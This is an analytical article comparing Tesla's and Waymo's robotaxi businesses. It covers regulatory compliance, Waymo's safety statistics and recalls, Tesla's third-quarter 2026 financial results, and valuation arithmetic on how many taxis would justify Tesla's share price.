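However, the cost of the car is a small part of Waymo's current losses. Hong reported that Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter. Waymo gave roughly 6.5 million rides that quarter, so if it accounted for even half of the loss, it lost more than $150 a ride. Most of this money presumably went to developing the technology and expanding to new cities. Waymo can spread those costs over more rides as it grows, so the price of the car will matter more once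 both companies are large.

Both companies also pay people to clean and charge the cars and to help cars that get stuck. In California, Waymo's staff helped its cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, about four times per 100 rides. If each case took two minutes, that would be about 60 hours of work a day statewide. Waymo describes this help as giving the software information about its surroundings, while Tesla's staff can drive a stuck car.

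### Why Waymo avoids the certification dispute

Waymo's vehicles keep their steering wheels and pedals. The Jaguar I-Pace and the Hyundai Ioniq 5 are ordinary cars also sold to the public. The Ojai, a van from the Chinese-owned brand Zeekr, has manual controls too. Washenko (2026) reported in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* that Waymo had opened the Ojai to everyone in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles by August.

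Waymo's cars have a foot brake and mirrors, so they can meet the federal standards for that equipment whether a human or software is driving, as long as Waymo's modifications leave it working. NHTSA therefore has no reason to ask Waymo what it asked Tesla about the Cybercab's missing brake pedal. Waymo also needs no exemption, so the yearly limit on exempted vehicles does not apply to it.

NHTSA estimates that manual controls cost about $995 per vehicle, a small price for this freedom. They also let someone get in and drive a stuck car away. The main drawback is that Waymo has to keep a driver's seat that no passenger may use.

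Tesla's Model Y taxis have the same legal advantage, so Tesla could keep running them if NHTSA found the Cybercab noncompliant. But Kothari reported in November that Tesla also plans a Model Y without a steering wheel or pedals for its robotaxi fleet. That version would presumably raise the same compliance questions as the Cybercab.

### Waymo's safety studies

Waymo's latest safety analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026. It compares crashes that Waymo reported to NHTSA, regardless of fault, with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas. Because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to match where its cars drive. For the "any injury" comparison, it also raises the human rate because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police.

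| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The reduction was 93% for crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% for those that injured cyclists. It was smallest for rear-end crashes, at 48%, which is unsurprising because even a very careful driver can do little about a car coming from behind.

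Waymo did the analysis itself, which is a reason for caution, but it publishes the mileage and a list of the crashes so others can check the results. Its methods come from peer-reviewed papers. One of them covered about 56 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The reduction was 92% in Waymo's analysis at 170 million miles and is now 95%, so there is no sign that Waymo became less safe as it grew.

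In a separate study, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were nearly as large when the comparison included only human drivers in recent car models, which have better safety features.

Waymo's cars often have nobody inside to get hurt, which may explain a little of the difference in injuries, but not most of it. Hubbard found that 47.9% of their California miles in the third quarter had no rider aboard. But Waymo counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including people in other vehicles and on foot. Its airbag result, which does not depend on whether anyone is in the car, shows about the same improvement.

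The analysis also leaves out freeways and does not adjust for time of day. Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because it has not driven enough miles. Crash statistics also miss harm that doesn't involve a collision. thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March.

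Tesla's record is too short to show whether its cars are as safe as Waymo's. Waymo has 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin. At that rate, a service would average 1.6 injury crashes over the 3.1 million miles for which Tesla reports no injuries, and would have a 20% chance of having none. Tesla's cars could therefore be as safe as Waymo's or safer, but a record with no injuries would not be very surprising even if they were somewhat more dangerous.

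Total crash rates are weak evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than Tesla's. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, counting any contact. Tesla's driverless cars had about nine per million miles between late July and the end of September, under federal rules that leave out some minor contacts. The evidence is weak because Tesla had only 15 crashes in that period and the figures come from different cities.

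### Waymo's recalls and federal investigations

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Waymo's cars behave around stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled its software over the problem that December. The agency opened another investigation in January 2026, after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

Tesla's supporters cite Waymo's recalls. In the online forum thread *Waymo robotaxi service bigger, more available than Tesla*, one participant responded to a list of Waymo's advantages by citing a recall of more than 1,200 of its cars for faulty software. Waymo issued that recall in May 2025 because the cars could run into gates and chains. The recall shows that Waymo's software makes mistakes a human would rarely make, but not that its cars crash more often overall. Waymo can fix such faults by updating the software.

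Waymo has also had to limit its service. It stopped using freeways for more than two months and resumed at the end of July 2026. Its rides in California fell in July and August, then reached a record of about 357,000 a week in September.

### The case for Tesla

Tesla can build cars on a scale that Waymo cannot match. At its rated capacity, the Texas plant would make about 2,400 Cybercabs a week. Waymo reportedly wants to grow from 8,000 vehicles at the end of 2026 to 20,000 a year later, which would mean adding about 230 a week. Tesla plans to end Cybertruck production in Texas next summer to make room for more Cybercabs, according to Kothari. Tesla also has millions of customer cars that supply driving data and may one day join its taxi fleet.

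If the same software could drive safely almost everywhere, Tesla could add cities quickly and charge less than Waymo. Supporters expect a tipping point after which Tesla's driverless miles "will fly past Waymo's", according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla vs. Waymo Continued, & Elon Musk’s Big 2025 Robotaxi Rollout Miss* (2025). Tesla's growth in Austin is the best evidence for their view so far.

The argument depends on robotaxi companies being limited by the supply of cars. At present that does not seem to be the case, since Tesla has plenty of unused factory capacity. Waymo's empty miles also suggest that cars can outnumber the riders who want them, although Hubbard notes that preparations for new areas may explain some of the increase in those miles. Lower fares could attract more riders, but probably not enough for the two million Cybercabs Musk eventually wants in the United States. At 125,000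 a year, Tesla would need 16 years to build them.

### The case for Waymo

Waymo has already dealt with many of the problems Tesla now faces. It has run driverless cars for years and in many more cities than Tesla, and its injury record is long enough to persuade regulators and insurers. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports Waymo's argument that developing driver assistance into full self-driving is a "false summit", a peak that only looks like the top from below. Musk's missed dates support this argument. But Tesla now runs cars with nobody aboard in eight cities, so this approach has taken it further than the argument would suggest.

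Waymo is also still growing. In late October, it was adding nearly 250 square miles of service across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Investors put $16 billion into Waymo in February, and it borrowed another $5 billion in October. Hyundai plans to build "tens of thousands" of Ioniq 5 robotaxis for it. If they arrive on time, Waymo may not need a factory like Tesla's for several years.

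Waymo's targets also deserve some skepticism. Waymo said in its *2025 year in review* (2025) that it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In October it was giving a little over half that many. Its record September in California was only about 8% above the previous weekly peak in April, although it had more cars.

### What would show that either was winning

The most useful comparison would be paid driverless rides in the same quarter, because that count leaves out supervised rides, empty miles and parked cars, which can make a service look larger than it is. Waymo now gives roughly seven rides for every one of Tesla's, if the estimate based on Tesla's mileage is about right.

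Tesla would be winning if that ratio fell toward one over several quarters, in many cities besides Austin, while its injury crash rate stayed close to Waymo's. Waymo would be winning if it reached 20,000 vehicles, kept most of its lead in rides and lost much less money on each ride. The number of Cybercabs built would be a poor measure of Tesla's progress, because Tesla could make thousands more without having anywhere for them to drive.

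## How investors judged the plan

Tesla described its plan to sell the Cybercab the same evening it reported a 43% fall in quarterly profit. Selling $29,990 cars to private buyers could account for very little of the company's market value of about $1.5 trillion. Investors who believed in the Cybercab were mostly counting on the taxi business, which had barely begun to earn money.

### The third-quarter results

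| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $28.10 billion | $28.05 billion | −0.2% |
| Research and development | $1.63 billion | $2.76 billion | +69% |
| Operating income | $1.62 billion | $718 million | −56% |
| Net income | $1.37 billion | $787 million | −43% |
| Capital spending | $2.25 billion | $4.73 billion | +110% |

The research figures come from Jadeja's *Tesla's Profit Fell 43% and the Stock Held Up. Here's Why* (2026), and the rest come from Xinhua's *Tesla's Q3 net profit falls 43 pct* (2026).

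Operating income is what a company has left after paying to make its products and to run and develop the business. Net income also reflects taxes, interest and investments. Tesla's investments raised its net income slightly that quarter. 东方财富网 reported that a gain of about $290 million on bitcoin outweighed a $142 million loss on Tesla's stake in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

Tesla's gross profit, which is revenue minus the cost of the products sold, rose by about 9%. Research spending rose by $1.13 billion, more than the $0.9 billion fall in operating income, so operating income would have risen from a year earlier if Tesla had held research spending steady. But some of the decline was outside Tesla's control. 苏 reported that revenue from regulatory credits, which Tesla earns under emissions rules and sells to other carmakers, fell 73% to $113 million.

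### Paying for robotaxis, robots and chips

Cars still supplied 73% of Tesla's revenue. Tesla counts robotaxi fares under services, which grew 33% to $4.61 billion, according to 정 (2026), in *테슬라 3분기 매출 0.2% 감소⋯AI 투자에 자본지출 급증*. Driverless rides contributed almost nothing to that total. Tesla gave an estimated 68,000 rides in its best week up to mid-October. At $7.50 each, based on the introductory fare in Dallas, a whole quarter at that pace would bring in about $6.6 million, or 0.02% of Tesla's revenue.

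People who buy Model Ys are helping to pay for the Cybercab, along with Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and a chip plant called Terafab. In the third quarter, Tesla's free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) was $1.53 billion. But Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B*, showed that $2.59 billion of its operating cash came from changes in working capital, which depend heavily on when a company pays its bills and collects what customers owe. Without those changes, free cash flow would have been about minus $1.1 billion, similar to the second quarter.

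Tesla also spent less than expected. Analysts had forecast about $7.5 billion of capital spending for the quarter, according to 苏, and Tesla cut its minimum for the year from $25 billion to $20 billion. Tesla may be managing its cash carefully, or some projects may be running late. But its finance chief, Taneja, said in July that capital spending would grow for two or three years, according to CFO Dive, and he repeated in October that it would keep rising.

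Tesla can afford this spending for some time. It had $45 billion in cash and investments at the end of September and had arranged to borrow up to $30 billion. But 东方财富网 reported that Terafab alone may cost more than $100 billion, so the Cybercab has to compete with much larger projects for money.

### The share price

Tesla's shares traded at $373.71 on October 20, according to Garza (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ:TSLA) Shares Climb 1.5%*. They closed 3.4% higher the next day, at $386.47. Tesla published its results and held its call after that close, so the rise came before investors had heard Moravy's plan. Richmond (2026), in *Live*, linked the gain to SpaceX's results, which had beaten analysts' expectations. Tesla owned a stake in SpaceX, and the two companies were considering a merger.

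The shares rose more than 2% in after-hours trading, then fell, and at one point were down more than 3%. On October 22, *Roboter statt Autos* (2026) reported that Tesla had lost the previous day's gain. Jadeja reports a fall of only 0.91% "on earnings day". That cannot refer to October 21, but it may describe the close on October 22 if the shares had recovered by then. At midday on October 27, the shares were at $382.90, about 1% below the last close before the results.

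None of these share price moves shows how investors judged the Cybercab, because they received a lot of other news within the same few hours. They learned that profit had fallen sharply, that adjusted earnings of 48 cents a share had beaten the 45 cents analysts expected, that Tesla was cutting its capital spending, and that unsupervised driving for customer cars would come later than Musk had suggested. Musk also discussed Optimus at length. The Cybercab plan may have pushed the price up while other news pushed it down.

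The share price reaction to Tesla's July results suggests that many investors were more concerned about its cash than its robotaxis. In July, Tesla announced its first 380,000 unsupervised miles along with weak earnings and record capital spending, and its shares fell 13%, according to S&P Global's *Tesla shares slide as multibillion-dollar capex surge commences* (2026). In October, when Tesla spent less than expected, its shares moved far less.

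### What selling 10,000 Cybercabs would bring in

If Tesla sold 10,000 Cybercabs to private buyers in a year at $29,990 each, it would take in about $300 million, or 1% of its revenue for a single quarter. Subscriptions would add about $36 million a year at $299 a month, or $14 million at the $115 that Musk has suggested.

Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 3.95 billion shares. The $300 million is therefore less than eight cents a share before subtracting the cost of building the cars, and Tesla's share price often moves more than that in a few minutes.

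Even if Tesla ran the Texas plant at full capacity and sold all 125,000 cars, the cars would bring in $3.75 billion a year, about 3.5% of the $107 billion in revenue that analysts expected for 2026. Tesla would also have to find that many buyers each year in just eight cities.

Tesla could earn much more from a Cybercab it keeps than from one it sells. If the car drove 50,000 miles a year with a rider aboard for 52% of them, the share for Waymo's cars in California, it would take in about $45,900 a year. That assumes Tesla's introductory Dallas fares and an average ride of 4.25 miles. A private owner would pay Tesla only slightly more, about $47,600, over five years. Tesla would have to pay the taxi's running costs and would not get the purchase price up front, but the difference is still large enough to explain why Musk wants Tesla to keep most of the cars, and why investors ask about the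 taxi network more than about private sales.

### Analysts' valuations

Jadeja reported that Tesla traded at 159 times its expected annual earnings, while General Motors traded at six times. At six times expected earnings, a Tesla share would be worth about $14, and at 30 times, which is generous for an established company, about $72. The remaining $310 or so of the October price depends on Tesla eventually earning far more than analysts expect in the near term, whether from taxis, robots, software or batteries.

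Jadeja, who edits the price targets desk at the financial site 24/7 Wall St., rated the shares a hold, with a 12-month target of $404.84. In the site's optimistic case of $466.97, robotaxis bring in revenue in 2027, demand for Tesla's large grid batteries stays strong, and subscriptions for supervised driving keep growing. In its sceptical case of $363.68, Tesla's spending keeps rising, its margins shrink, and regulators delay its driving software and robotaxis.

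Other analysts were also cautious. Their average price target was $397.83, about 3% above the share price before the results. The day before Tesla reported, 21 analysts recommended neither buying nor selling the stock (Jadeja, 2026, *Tesla Reports With 21 Analysts on Hold*).

The 24/7 Wall St. cases seem too close together. The sceptical one implies a loss of only 6%, less than half the shares' fall on one day in July. Over the previous year, the shares had traded between $297 and $499. The narrow range probably comes from the method, which relies mainly on price-to-earnings ratios and other analysts' targets, and also uses the current share price as an input. Such a method can estimate the future price if investors keep valuing Tesla much as they do now, but it is harder to judge whether they should. If they came to doubt the taxi business and paid 80 times expected earnings instead of 159,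 the shares would lose about half their value.

### How many taxis the optimistic case needs

Neither price target comes with a published fleet size, but a rough calculation shows how much profit the taxis would need to make. If they account for half of Tesla's $1.5 trillion value, and investors will pay 30 times the annual profit of a mature taxi business, the taxis must earn $25 billion a year after tax, or about $32 billion before tax at the federal rate of 21%.

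How many cars that takes depends on fares and costs. Tesla told analysts that it was aiming for a running cost of 30 cents a mile, according to 东方财富网. The table shows three cases: the target cost, twice that cost, and the target cost with the fare cut to $1 for each mile with a rider aboard. In all three, each car drives 50,000 miles a year.

| Per car, per year | Dallas fares, 30 cents a mile | Dallas fares, 60 cents a mile | $1 fares, 30 cents a mile |
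|---|---|---|---|
| Fares | $45,900 | $45,900 | $26,000 |
| Running costs | $15,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| Left over | $30,900 | $15,900 | $11,000 |
| Taxis needed | 1.0 million | 2.0 million | 2.9 million |

Even in the most favorable column, Tesla needs a million taxis, more than the Texas plant could sustain at its present capacity. If a Cybercab lasts 300,000 miles, it wears out after six years at this pace, so a plant making 125,000 a year can keep at most 750,000 on the road. A million taxis would also have to provide nearly 120 million rides a week, more than 200 times Waymo's current number. Tesla would probably have to cut fares to attract that many riders, so the last column is more realistic for a very large fleet.

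The longer the taxi business takes to mature, the more it must be worth when it does. An investor who wants a return of 10% a year and expects to wait eight years needs its value to roughly double in that time.

A much smaller fleet could still greatly increase Tesla's profits. At Dallas fares and the target cost, 100,000 taxis would earn about $3.1 billion a year after costs, more than Tesla's annual operating income at its third-quarter rate. The Texas plant could build that many in under a year. Taneja expects robotaxis to contribute substantial profit in 2027. This calculation is the strongest support for his forecast, but it assumes that Tesla can put that many cars to work.

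Recent growth rates are a poor guide to how quickly that could happen. On the October call, an analyst asked when robotaxis would matter to earnings if their driverless miles kept growing by about 15% a week. At that rate, weekly mileage would multiply by about 1,400 in a year. Starting from Tesla's best week up to mid-October, it would reach some 800 million miles, which would require more than 800,000 cars, and Tesla would run out of cars long before then.

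### Musk's 15 percent forecast

According to 凤凰网, Musk forecast at the December 3 shareholder meeting that in the long term the Cybercab would supply about 15% of Tesla's revenue, humanoid robots 80% and everything else 5%. The account gives no date for this split and no figure for total revenue, so the 15% could represent very different amounts of money.

If Tesla's other businesses just kept their present size and made up 5% of total revenue, Tesla would take in more than $2 trillion a year. The Cybercab's share would be about $320 billion, which would require some seven million taxis at Dallas fares, more than three times Musk's eventual goal for the United States. If total revenue instead stayed at the $107 billion expected for 2026, the Cybercab's share would be $16 billion, which about 350,000 taxis could earn at the same fares. But Tesla's other businesses would then have to shrink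 to 5% of today's revenue, which Musk surely does not expect.

The forecast also attributes less of Tesla's value to the Cybercab than many robotaxi enthusiasts do. If investors divided the company's $1.5 trillion value as the forecast does, the Cybercab business would need to be worth only about $230 billion. Roughly 300,000 taxis might be enough to support that value under the table's most favorable assumptions. Optimus would need to be worth $1.2 trillion, and Musk did not expect to start delivering the robots to outside customers until about the end of 2027.
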